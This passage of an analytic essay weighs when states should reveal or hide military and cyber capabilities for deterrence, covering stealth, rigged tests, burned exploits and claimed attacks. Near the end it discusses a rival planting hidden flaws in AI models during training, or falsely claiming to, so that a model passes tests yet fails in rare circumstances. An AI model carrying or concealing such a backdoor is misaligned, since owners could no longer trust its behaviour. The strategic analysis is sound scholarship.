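The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007. It released American intercepts of Soviet air defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Listening to low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and Green and Long expected their powerful, slow-moving air defence forces to resist an overhaul. They suggest that this may explain the decision, which is plausible. The case is weak evidence about deterrence, however, because the administration wanted to embarrass the Soviet government, not to stop it from doing anything.

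The theory also supports the American decision to hide the tracking of Soviet missile submarines. It is harder to say how much of the later loss came from the navy spy ring's disclosure, because Holmes attributes the Soviet submarines' move closer to home partly to general improvements in Western anti-submarine methods and partly to longer-range missiles, which let the Soviets follow an old preference for defence.

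These cases support the theory but are a weak test of it. Green and Long chose them, and anyone who judges decades later whether a capability was unique and whether the rival could respond already knows the outcome, while an official at the time would have had to guess. Each American secret programme has its own list of people allowed to know about it, and Green and Long report that even the Pentagon officials with access to all of their department's programmes may not know about those of the intelligence agencies. An official might therefore judge a capability unique without knowing that another agency has one like it. Secrecy also limits war games. One American wargamer used the phrase "magic pixie dust" for what players without access are told, which is only that some secret capability exists and will work.

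Official policy had already accepted that some secrets were worth giving up. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, promised, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." His statement doesn't specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

### What the stealth aircraft show

Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank in Washington, offers more detailed criteria in *Selective Disclosure* (2020). He asks how important the rival thinks the capability is, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly it could counter the capability, how much effort this would take, and how easily the revealing state could move on to something new. The speed of a countermeasure corresponds to r, and the effort to the cost of repairs. The ability to move on is close to Green and Long's uniqueness, but Mahnken considers what the state could build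 next as well as what it already has.

On these criteria, governments have good reason to hide their electronic warfare and code-breaking capabilities, which Mahnken lists among the most closely guarded secrets because a rival can counter them quickly. Most cyber sabotage belongs in the same group. By contrast, the US Air Force declassified a satellite programme partly to deter attacks on its satellites. The programme watches other satellites in high orbit, and a state that learns about it still cannot easily avoid being seen.

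Mahnken's main example is stealth, the technology that makes an aircraft very hard to detect by radar. The F-117 attack aircraft became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. It displayed the B-2 bomber 12 days later. Soviet defences centred on radar, so stealth threatened an enormous investment. Mahnken treats the unveilings as part of a long American effort to make Moscow spend money on defending its own territory and so have less to spend on threatening others.

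The American government had unusually good information about Soviet radar. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States between 1977 and 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Few governments considering a disclosure can know as much about how fast their rival would respond.

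The disclosures were less strategic than this suggests. American magazines had reported on stealth since 1975. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, announced the technology in August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The programme's managers were shocked. The Reagan administration, which had accused its predecessor of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Mahnken also reports that after the F-117 was deployed, the Soviets raised their air defence budget by 8 percent a year. Some of that increase may have been a response to leaks and Brown's announcement, since the aircraft was in service for five years before its unveiling.

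Green and Long argue that a state can sometimes show what a capability does while misleading its rival about how it works. After French intelligence learned what Soviet spies were looking for in the West, the United States allegedly fed them false information, including about stealth. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long conclude that the Soviets learned enough to take stealth seriously but too little to defeat it. The deception may have helped, but it is hard to attribute the delay to it, because the 1985 estimate had already projected that old sensors and a slow development process would leave the Soviets vulnerable for at least a decade.

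Stealth is also a poor analogy for sabotage. Mahnken distinguishes secret programmes of this kind from Green and Long's clandestine capabilities. The Soviets could not change the physics of radar, so a stealth bomber's r stays close to 1 for years. Revealing one is therefore more like revealing a missile than a software flaw.

The purpose was different too. Countermeasures help a state that wants its rival to waste money, but they remove the threat if the state wants to deter a project. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile, both very expensive, in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Mahnken doubts that this approach would work as well against China, which has a much larger economy than the Soviet Union had. Provoking countermeasures could work against a project only if the repairs cost so much that the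 target gave up, as in the example with a repair bill of 30.

### Bluffing with a rigged test

A state can also appear to demonstrate a capability it does not have. In the four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead in flight with an interceptor. The organisers had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had hit, but in the first three tests the interceptor missed by too much. For the fourth, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily. The interceptor hit, and officials presented the result as a success. According to Mahnken, the deception was at first meant to hide the true state of American missile defence from the Soviets, and later to make them spend money on countering it.

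A bluffer has no capability to lose, so it can ignore r. But bluffing makes it harder for everyone who demonstrates later to raise π, the target's confidence, because a rival that has caught one government rigging a test has reason to doubt the next test, even if it is genuine. The Pentagon ended its deception partly because it recognized that Soviet discovery would damage the image of American technological superiority. It had also become hard to present the system as reliable after the early misses.

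Soviet leaders seem to have worried about American missile defence. Their ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that they treated President Reagan's statement about it as a real threat. Mahnken connects this worry to the challenge of American technology in general. Nobody can tell how much one rigged test added to what Reagan had said and what the Soviets already believed.

Mahnken also suggests showing real capabilities that are close to obsolete, which he calls divestiture. In the model, the deterrer loses little by disclosing them, because it gives up something it was about to lose anyway. This ought to appeal to holders of cyber capabilities, since the flaws they exploit may now be short-lived. But a target that has repaired the flaw it was shown has no reason to fear that one, and will stay out only if it infers that the deterrer has others. Mahnken thinks a state that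 repeatedly hides capabilities and later reveals them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve.

### Copying and the cost of keeping secrets

In the model, the deterrer loses nothing when disclosure succeeds, but others may copy the capability as well as repair the vulnerability it exploits. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise this problem of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, in *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long. If the expected harm from copying is 30 or more in the model, hiding is at least as good as disclosure even if disclosure is certain to deter, because the deterrer suffers that harm whether or not disclosure deters.

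Green and Long replied in the same exchange that their theory already covers part of the problem, because a capability that others can easily duplicate has little left to spread. The harder case is a unique capability with a high r. Their theory gives no clear answer there, because the capability's uniqueness is a reason to hide it while a weak response is a reason to show it. The risk of copying is another reason to hide it.

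How much a state loses by revealing a capability depends partly on how hard it is to copy. Seeing a stealth aircraft did not enable the Soviets to build one soon. The CIA estimated in 1984 that any Soviet stealth programme was at a very early stage, and that a new system took about a decade to develop. Knowing about the B-1 bomber did, however, influence the design of the Soviet Tu-160. A software exploit is much easier to copy, because a rival that obtains the code can use it against anyone who has not yet patched the vulnerability. Demonstrating a cyber capability without handing over the code reduces this risk, but gives the target weaker evidence that the capability is real.

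The model's loss of 30 from hiding the capability leaves out other drawbacks of secrecy. Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. It can also prevent a force from learning to use its own weapons. The French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in such secrecy in the 1860s that it had little opportunity to work out how to use it, and the weapon had minimal effect in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Holmes makes the same point about any weapon whose operators never practise under realistic conditions. If lack of practice cut the real chance of success in the model from 80 percent to 60 percent, the deterrer's loss from hiding the capability would be 50 instead of 30. A state may not discover this until it tries to use the weapon, so it can overestimate s while the target underestimates it.

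### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Mahnken thinks states should generally reveal capabilities in peacetime, because crises are confusing and a new weapon is unlikely to change the political reasons for a conflict that has already begun. Jensen and colleagues partly disagree. They built a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender who are long-term rivals, and found three situations in which it is rational to reveal a secret capability.

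They call one of these "reveal to substitute". A state is much stronger than its rival, but the rival does not know it. Showing the capability corrects the mistake and replaces a more dangerous display, such as sending aircraft carriers. The illustration here is similar, since the target believes 30 percent and the truth is 80 percent. The large gap in strength that the CSIS researchers require also makes sense in those terms, because a capability far above the threshold can lose more of its effect and still deter.

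In "reveal to reduce risk", the two sides are about equal and the rival is gambling. Its leaders may feel that they are already losing and so take chances they would otherwise refuse, a pattern described in prospect theory. Revealing the capability is supposed to make them think again and give both sides time to negotiate. In the illustration, if holding off feels to the leaders like a loss of 20 rather than zero, the target with a project worth 100 gives up only when sabotage has at least a 90 percent chance of success. The 80 percent capability therefore cannot deter it, even if it loses nothing by being revealed. Revealing a capability helps much more if the leaders have misjudged the odds than if they know the odds and are gambling anyway, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which is the case. The CSIS researchers accept that this approach requires extensive intelligence about the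 rival's leadership.

The remaining situation, "reveal to compensate", arises when a war elsewhere makes a state look weak. Western weapons, many of them old, have destroyed some of Russia's newest formations in Ukraine, so Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States does. Looking weak would matter if a target were near its threshold for going ahead with a project. If its estimate of the chance of sabotage fell from 75 to 50 percent, it would go ahead with a project it had ruled out. A display that restored its earlier estimate would deter it again, provided the target could not fix the vulnerability the display revealed.

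By the same reasoning, a state with a good reputation has less need to reveal anything, and a state has a reason to make its rival look weak. Jensen and colleagues describe social media accounts, some of them probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party, that published simulated battles and stories of American failures against the Houthi movement in Yemen. If such stories lower expectations of American power, China can keep its own new weapons hidden for longer.

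Jensen and colleagues mostly illustrate their three situations with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and they have in mind capabilities such as hypersonic missiles and space weapons. Although a rival cannot remove the threat from a missile within days, the researchers warn that revealing too much too early gives an adversary time to develop countermeasures.

A short crisis helps when a capability depends on an unrepaired weakness, as Healey argued. In the earlier example, r is 0.9 on the day after disclosure and 0.1 six months later. If the true chance is 80 percent, the target initially faces a 72 percent chance of sabotage, just above the 70 percent that deters it. Deterrence might hold through a short confrontation if the target cannot find the weakness quickly. A project that can wait six months would face only an 8 percent chance.

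## Ways to demonstrate a cyber capability

A state can reveal a cyber capability by disclosing a flaw to the target, attacking openly, taking credit for an earlier attack, staging a test or talking about its forces. These methods differ in the evidence they give the target and in how much they help it make repairs.

*Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013), a RAND study for the Pentagon, explored ways to demonstrate a cyber capability and warned that they could backfire. According to the trade journalist Chandler Harris, Libicki thinks a display should declare that a state has the capability, suggest that the state might use it in a particular situation, and indicate that this would really hurt. The most obvious method is to hack into an enemy's system, leave a sign of who was there, and hope that somebody tells the country's leaders.

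The main difficulty is that a past break-in is weak evidence that the same state can break in again. RAND's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, an earlier book by Libicki, explains that the intruder sees little of the target's repairs and can only guess what another attack would achieve. The target may also overestimate its repairs and so not be deterred.

So the target has to judge whether the old way in still works and, if not, whether the intruder has another. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that its repairs have failed and a 50 percent chance that the intruder has another way in, and assumes that either way in would be certain to work. Its estimate of the chance of a successful second attack is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. In the earlier example, the target gave up only if that chance was at least 70 percent. To reach that figure, it would have to think the chance of another way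 in was at least two in three, and the first break-in gives it little evidence about that.

Breaking in is also easier than causing damage, which requires knowing what makes the system fail and stopping the administrators from quickly repairing it. Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a magazine summary of the RAND study, adds that a break-in may still frighten a target that cannot tell whether the intruder could also cause damage. This is more likely to work on a careless government than on a project with good engineers.

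Libicki suggests repeating the demonstration, preferably with new flaws, until the target believes that the attacker can get in whenever it likes. If the target starts with no idea of the odds and treats all attempts as alike, a standard rule of probability puts the chance of another success at two in three after one success and three in four after two. But the attempts are not alike, and RAND's book points out that once an attacker has used its best flaws, the remaining ones may do less damage, work in fewer circumstances or require riskier methods, such as recruiting an insider. Each demonstration therefore gives the target more reason to believe in the attacker's skill but leaves the attacker with fewer good flaws to use.

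### Burning one exploit to advertise others

Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose demonstrating a capability without attacking. The sender writes privately to the rival's leaders, states its demand and tells them about a flaw in their systems that they had not discovered. It may also tell them where to find the faulty code or destructive software that it has already planted. The rival can check these claims for itself.

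Because the rival will repair that flaw, the threat comes from the exploits the sender still has. Neuman and Poznansky argue that the rival can be reasonably sure these are at least as damaging, since a state would not normally give away its best one. Sacrificing something that took time and skill to build also suggests that the sender cares about the dispute, and its choice of what to give up can indicate how much. Revealing a way to block access to a database is a milder message than revealing a way to cut off a region's power and water.

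The weak point is that the target has to infer that the deterrer has more exploits. A deterrer with only one could burn it and hope the target assumed there were others. In the earlier example, where the deterrer loses 30 on average if it hides its capability, a deterrer with a single exploit would burn it only if the chance of deterring the target were above 70 percent, because it would have nothing left to attack with if the target went ahead. A deterrer with two equally good and unrelated exploits risks nothing by burning one, because it could still attack with the other.

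If burning an exploit always deterred, states with only one would burn it too, and the target could no longer assume that the sender had another. Suppose half the states that have any exploit have two. In equilibrium, one in seven of the single-exploit states burns its only exploit, and the target gives up 70 percent of the time. After seeing an exploit burned, the target is 87.5 percent sure that the sender has another, which is just enough to make it willing to give up. Burning cuts the expected loss of a state with two exploits from 30 to 9, but the target still goes ahead 30 percent of the time.

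This calculation assumes that disclosing the first exploit does not weaken the second. Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that it might, because several cyber weapons can rely on the same way into a system. They think the risk will shrink as attackers build more specialised tools, and quote Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that attackers often have to make a tool by hand for a specific target. But an exploit made for one target is harder to replace, and the rival learns little from seeing it about what the sender could do elsewhere.

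The rival may also misread the message. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a state can disclose a flaw without any threat as a gesture of goodwill, so a rival might mistake a poorly worded threat for help. A rival that understands the threat may still not care enough to give in. Neuman and Poznansky doubt that Taiwan would surrender its sovereignty to prevent a train derailment, and they expect cyber threats to work mostly when lesser interests are at stake. The method is therefore less useful against a project that a government considers vital, unless the threat is to stop the project itself.

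### Attacks that the victim can trace

The commander of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has asked for "loud" cyber weapons, which a victim could easily discover and trace to the United States. Goines (2017), an Air Force lawyer, explains their appeal in *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox*. If the United States responds to an intrusion secretly, the intruder may not notice the response or may blame someone else for it, and conclude that the intrusion went unpunished. An open response shows which assets the United States will defend and that it is able and willing to hurt an attacker.

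A victim has good reason to believe in a weapon that has just damaged its systems, at least if it knows the damage was an attack. RAND's book warns that a state could announce retaliation, carry it out and find that nobody noticed. The attacker therefore has to choose effects that are easy to see, such as a service outage, which may do less harm and be easier to reverse than subtle data corruption. A visible attack is thus weak evidence that the attacker can carry out the quiet sabotage that could ruin a long project, since much of that sabotage works by looking like an ordinary fault.

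A loud attack reveals the flaw it exploits and may also expose several secret attacks, because the victim can compare the code with samples from earlier intrusions and recognise the same maker. If an intelligence agency was using the same flaw to spy, the victim's repairs will end its access. Goines found no sign that this had yet led to disaster, but he expected the danger to grow as the armed forces used loud weapons more often.

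Goines's remedy is a working group of all the American agencies with cyber capabilities. It would keep one list of the flaws and exploits they hold and set binding rules on who may use each. He would leave out technology companies, which would have a duty to fix the flaws in their own products. He had to infer from unclassified documents how the government approved attacks, so the gaps he identified may not all have existed. The list would also be an attractive target for theft.

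The working group would not solve the basic problem that a loud attack, even one meant as a demonstration, is still an attack. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, argues that only attacks on real foreign targets prove that a cyber capability can hurt, although deterrence is meant to make such attacks unnecessary. A state that wants to demonstrate its power before a rival does anything wrong has to attack without provocation, which the rival may reasonably treat as aggression. If the state waits for a provocation, it may be unable to demonstrate anything until the project it wanted to deter is under way.

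### Claiming an operation afterwards

A state that has already attacked can use the result as evidence of its capability. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes the secrecy an attack needs beforehand for technical reasons from secrecy afterwards about who did it, which is mainly a political choice.

Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to stay silent when they do not need the victim to change its behaviour. A spy who admits to reading a government's files may lose access and gains nothing. An attacker that wants to coerce its victim has more reason to claim credit, because a past success makes threats of future attacks more believable. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski applies this to Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Russia wanted to influence events rather than get credit, and American uncertainty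 about who was responsible made a firm response harder.

If the victim of a cyberattack has already found and repaired the flaw it exploited, the attacker can claim responsibility without revealing anything more about the flaw, though doing so gives up deniability and invites retaliation. The repair also limits the claim's value as a threat, because the attacker can no longer use that flaw against the victim. Others may doubt the claim unless the attacker supplies details that only it could know. RAND's book notes that a state might take credit for someone else's attack, or confess to protect a weaker ally.

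States sometimes give up secrecy. *Public Secrets* (2023), a study of operations between 1996 and 2019, reports that attackers chose a public strategy in 20 percent of cases and defenders in 50 percent. These strategies include denials. Less democratic states tended toward denials, while democracies were more inclined to claim credit or name an attacker. The figures cover only operations that became known, so the true share of attackers who speak up is probably lower. *A sliding scale of secrecy*, which uses attacks between Iran and Israel in 2020 and 2021 as its example, also finds that governments now discuss cyberattacks more openly.

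The United States gradually became more open about its cyber operations. It never took credit for Stuxnet, which Libicki thinks it might have done if it had wanted the attack to deter others. By February 2016, however, Defence Secretary Ash Carter was saying publicly that Cyber Command was attacking Islamic State's networks to overload them and make the group lose confidence in them (Brookings, 2018). He described the intended effects but not the methods.

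In 2018 Cyber Command began posting samples of foreign malware on a public website where security companies could study them. This showed that the Americans had found their rivals' tools and made those tools less useful, without exposing America's own. In July 2020 President Trump told a newspaper columnist that he had authorised a cyberattack in 2018 on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda during American elections. Until then, public accounts of the attack had relied on unnamed officials. The admission came nearly two years after the attack and contained no technical detail, so it probably did little harm to American capabilities. It also did not obviously deter anyone, since American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2020 election as well.

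### Operations that officials acknowledged in 2025 and 2026

American officials have recently mentioned cyber operations mostly as part of larger military ones. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the commands that had supported the strike but did not say what it had done. A rival could learn from this that the Americans combine cyber operations with bombing, but it would have assumed that already.

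In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. President Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone off because of "a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to open a path for the force. Neither said outright that a cyberattack had cut the power, but many observers inferred it, and unnamed officials later told reporters that it had. But bombing can also cause a blackout, and a foreign government could not tell from the public statements how much the cyber operation had contributed.

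During the fighting in June 2025, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on Iran's Bank Sepah and on Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Many researchers suspect that the group works for Israel, but Israel has not acknowledged it. The claims were credible because customers had trouble using the bank and anyone could watch the money leave the exchange. Iran's government then severely restricted internet access nationwide, citing the danger of cyberattacks. This is some evidence of how a government reacts to a demonstrated capability, although Iran was also under air attack and had other reasons to control communications. Scholars whom Libicki cites had argued that the option to disconnect weakens cyber threats generally, though disconnecting does more economic damage as countries put more of their economy online.

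A rival learns more from these operations about American and Israeli skill than about its own weaknesses. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks a shortage of human experts has been the main constraint, and expects AI to ease it. If he is right, rivals may soon have reason to take general claims of skill more seriously than this record warrants.

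### Showing effects on a test range

A state can demonstrate its methods on its own equipment, without attacking anyone. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands, and a video of the smoking machine later became public. The researchers were investigating a danger to American power companies, but the video also gave foreign governments evidence that commands from a computer could destroy heavy machinery.

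A demonstration like this can prove that a type of machine is vulnerable, but not that the sender can reach the rival's machines. A target can also suspect a trick, as the rigged American missile defence test of 1984 showed. Inviting foreign experts to watch would make a trick harder, but they would learn what to protect.

Even an honest test may not predict what would happen in an attack. RAND's book reports that the same attack on the same test range can produce very different results, because a computer is always running other processes and may be in a slightly different state each time. The rival's software will also change in the months or years before an attack. The sender could make a demonstration more convincing by building a close copy of the rival's system, but this would show the rival how much the sender knew about that system and where to look.

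The most reliable test is on the real target. An attacker can run an attack up to the point just before anyone would notice, or send a signal to software it has planted and see whether it responds. This helps the attacker check whether its capability still works, but the target learns nothing unless the attacker tells it. Too many tests may alert the defenders, who will find and fix the weakness. The defenders may also notice and say nothing, or program their system to give the attacker false signs of success.

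### Budgets, units and exercises

Governments can also publicize their cyber forces without revealing any exploits. In 2015 the Pentagon published a cyber strategy that made giving the president offensive options an official task, as Defense Secretary Ash Carter pointed out in a speech at Stanford. That September President Obama told business leaders that the United States was "still the best at this" and could cause significant problems for many countries if it went on the offensive. Rivals can believe in a large, well-funded cyber force more easily than in a secret exploit, because budgets, recruitment and exercises are hard to fake for years.

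A government can publicize its cyber budget with almost no loss of capability, because the budget reveals no vulnerability that a target could patch. But a particular target learns very little from it. Libicki observes that a missile can hit anything within its range, whereas a general ability to mount cyberattacks is not an ability to attack a particular system. Even the attacker cannot be sure what it can do to a target until it has broken in. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, add that the right operation may not exist when a government wants it.

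Military leaders have sometimes asked for more offensive power in the hope that it will deter by itself. A commander of Cyber Command made that case to Congress in 2015. Libicki (2017) disputed it in his testimony to a congressional committee, *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture*. The Pentagon concluded in its 2023 strategy that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used alone do little to deter (quoted by Booth and Reddie).

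In RAND's book, Libicki warns against naming a target to make the threat more specific. If the United States threatened China's Three Gorges Dam in return for an attack on the Hoover Dam, China would probably protect its dam or take the controls offline. Libicki concludes that, in the long run, a cyber threat can be no worse for the target than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level. This limit may be high for a government that expects a project to transform its power, since it would probably pay a great deal to protect the project, but that protection would then remove most of the threat.

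Boasting can weaken deterrence in other ways. Libicki warns that if the United States keeps emphasising its cyber forces, a rival may conclude that the country has become less willing to use stronger weapons. American leaders might also frighten their own public, which would expect cyberattacks in return. Libicki expects a cyber threat, whose effects are uncertain, to deter less than a predictable threat of the same expected size, because a leader already inclined to take risks can tell himself that the cyberattack will fail.

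### Telling the rival's leaders privately

A sender can deliver most of these demonstrations in public or in private. It can pass a message through diplomats or intelligence officers, or leave something in the rival's network that only the intruder would have. For example, showing a minister the ministry's own secret plans would prove that somebody had been inside its computers without necessarily revealing how they got in.

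Poznansky and Perkoski, like Neuman and Poznansky, argue that leaders who receive a private threat can give in without public embarrassment and offer their own explanation for changing course. The public does not press them to retaliate, because it does not know what has happened. But the sender gives up the wider reputation that a public display would bring, so a private threat does nothing to deter other countries.

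Demonstrating the capability privately does not protect it, because the rival's leaders will tell their engineers. If the capability relies on a flaw in software that many countries use, the rival could also keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

A calling card may not persuade a country's leaders. RAND's book warns that officials might not pass it up to them, and that the evidence may be too technical for leaders to judge for themselves. They would then have to ask their own experts, who may deny that the intrusion was serious because they don't want to admit that they failed. A head of government who received the message directly would still have to rely on those experts.

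Researchers struggle to measure how often private threats work, because both sides have reasons to keep successful ones secret. Poznansky and Perkoski note that outsiders cannot tell whether a victim really does not know who attacked it or is only pretending not to. If a government abandoned a project after a private threat, the public would see only a change of policy. Studies of known cases may therefore undercount successes, though this is no reason to assume there were many.

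The methods compare as follows if the sender wants to stop one particular project.

| Method | How believable it is | What the sender loses | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning one exploit | High for the flaw itself, because the target can check it; lower for the exploits still hidden | That exploit and any others that use the same way in | Mostly general skill; the target will repair any weakness in the project that it learns about |
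| Attack that the victim can trace | High, if the victim recognises it as an attack | The flaw, the code and perhaps some spying operations; the victim may retaliate | General skill and willingness to attack |
| Claiming an operation afterwards | High with details only the attacker could know; otherwise doubtful | Little if the victim has already made repairs, apart from deniability | What the sender could do in the past |
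| Test range | Moderate, because the sender could rig the test | Little, unless the test copies the target's own system | That a type of machine is vulnerable, not that the sender can reach it |
| Budgets, units and exercises | High for the size of the force; low for any particular attack | Almost nothing | General skill only |
| Private message with proof of access | High, if it reaches the leaders and their experts confirm it | The access, once the target finds it | Possibly power over a particular project, until the target removes the intruder |

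## Threats that rely on the target's uncertainty

A state can also threaten sabotage without demonstrating anything. It hints that it might have a weapon, without naming one, and leaves the target to doubt its own systems. A hint gives the target's engineers nothing specific to repair, so r stays close to 1, but it is also much less convincing than a demonstration.

Such a threat deters only if the target suspects that somebody has tampered with its machines, software or supplies. The target then inspects them, which costs money and takes up its best engineers' time. Nobody can prove that a large system contains no hidden fault, so some doubt remains after the inspection. The target expects less from the project, and gives it up or proceeds more slowly.

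The earlier example, in which the target puts the chance of sabotage at 30 percent and expects to gain 40, shows how a threat that relies on uncertainty can fail. If vague warnings raise the target's estimate to 50 percent, it still expects to gain 20 and goes ahead. If an inspection costing 15 would lower the estimate to 20 percent, the target expects to gain 35 after paying for it, so it inspects and then goes ahead. The cost of inspection cannot make the target abandon the project, because the target can skip the inspection. In this case, the warnings have reduced its expected gain by 5 and delayed the project for as long as the inspection took. Doubt is therefore more likely to delay a project than to deter it.

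Doubt has more effect if a hidden fault could do harm as well as cause failure. Suppose the government has finished the system, and using it is worth 100 if it is sound but −300 if it has a hidden fault, perhaps one that would disable the government's forces in a war. If the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance of sabotage, the expected value of using the system is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. The government would not use it, even though it thought the system was probably sound.

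### Confidence in complex operations

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why states with private information miss bargains, applies a similar idea to military operations in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects very capable AI to speed up the cyber penetration of military systems, which is already happening. A commander cannot know whether a rival has got into the systems that matter or, when something breaks, whether the rival did it or the equipment was faulty. Fearon thinks this uncertainty should weaken a state's confidence in its ability to carry out almost any complex operation, in attack or defence. If both sides are in roughly the same position, it could be "a mild force for peace", because starting an operation would be riskier.

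Small doubts add up when many things must go right. If an operation has 50 steps and each has a 99 percent chance of working, the whole operation has about a 61 percent chance of success. If fear of penetration lowers the estimate for each step to 98 percent, the estimate for the whole operation falls to about 36 percent.

Fearon's argument requires each side to think more about its rival's hidden access than about its own. A side that thinks more about its own access becomes overconfident, as Austin Long warned. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the generals have been told and whether they have recently found an intruder.

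Fearon also warns that if only one state had AI that could find every intruder in its own systems and disable its rival's communications and sensors, that state could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a time. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without the rival noticing beforehand.

The argument applies less well to a research project. An army has to carry out a complicated attack correctly the first time, without rehearsing it under real conditions, but engineers can repeat a failed test. Doubt about their equipment slows them down, whereas it might persuade a general not to attack at all.

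### Real and claimed flaws in a rival's AI

An AI model could combine the two cases, since a government might build it as a project and then rely on it in military operations. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American AI systems during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work, and would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance. He notes that the same logic would apply if the countries swapped places.

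A false claim of sabotage could have some effect because a model could pass ordinary tests and still contain a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. In the example above, believing there was a 30 percent chance of such a flaw was enough to stop a government from using a system whose failure would be very damaging. But Delaney mentions the idea only in passing, in reply to the objection that the United States could protect its projects. He offers no evidence that a state could plant such a flaw in a well-guarded project or that a government would believe a rival who claimed to have done it.

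The owner could also train a clean model under tighter security. If this cost 15 and reduced the probability it assigns to sabotage to 5 percent, using the new model would be worth 95 − 15 − 15 = 65, so the owner would pay for the retraining. In the meantime, it could use the suspect model for commercial work, or for research in which people check the results. Doubt would keep the model out of the most dangerous uses for a while, but the owner would still have reason to keep developing better models.

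Anyone who claims to have sabotaged someone else's AI models has to decide how much detail to give. Naming a particular training run makes the claim easier to believe but tells the owner which model to examine or discard. Saying only that "some of your models" contain flaws keeps any real sabotage hidden, but it is less convincing because someone who had sabotaged nothing could say the same.

### The electricity grid

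In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Adam Khoja make the fullest case for ambiguity. They describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which a government can do with precise red lines but also with deliberate vagueness and continuing talks. They point out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But they accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would have little effect because the term is too vague.

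Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is the American electricity grid. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that no rival wants to find out how much damage would trigger a nuclear response.

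The absence of an attack is weak evidence of deterrence, because the rival might not have attacked anyway. Suppose a rival had a 10 percent chance of attacking the grid if undeterred and a 1 percent chance if deterred. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that deterrence was working would raise that estimate to only 52 percent after seeing no attack.

Rivals may not have been able to disrupt infrastructure by cyber means. The security company Dataminr argues that nobody is known to have done so on a wide scale, although the Caracas blackout of January 2026 may be an exception. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *'Volt Typhoon' Breaks Fresh Ground for China-Backed Cyber Campaigns*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Mandiant, says he believes China can disrupt critical infrastructure but notes that it has not demonstrated this. Rivals may also have had no reason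 to attack in peacetime, when a blackout would gain them little and they might want to save their access for a war.

Even if deterrence did protect the grid, the threat behind it was nuclear. The generals were vague about what would provoke a response, but every rival knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and that they would work. Delaney's example of ambiguity is similar. NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do to get shot down, and this still makes Russia more careful, but Russia knows that NATO has the means to shoot it down. Hidden sabotage leaves the target unsure whether the weapon exists at all, and neither example shows whether that kind of uncertainty deters.

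American strategists hoped that threatening cyberattacks would protect American infrastructure. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, describes a doctrine known as "mutually assured disruption", under which China would not turn off the lights in New York because the United States would turn them off in Beijing. In *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Rosenzweig (2024) concludes that China may no longer accept this logic. It may think that its defences are good, that America depends more on infrastructure than China does, or that it could bear the damage.

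### Chinese footholds in American infrastructure

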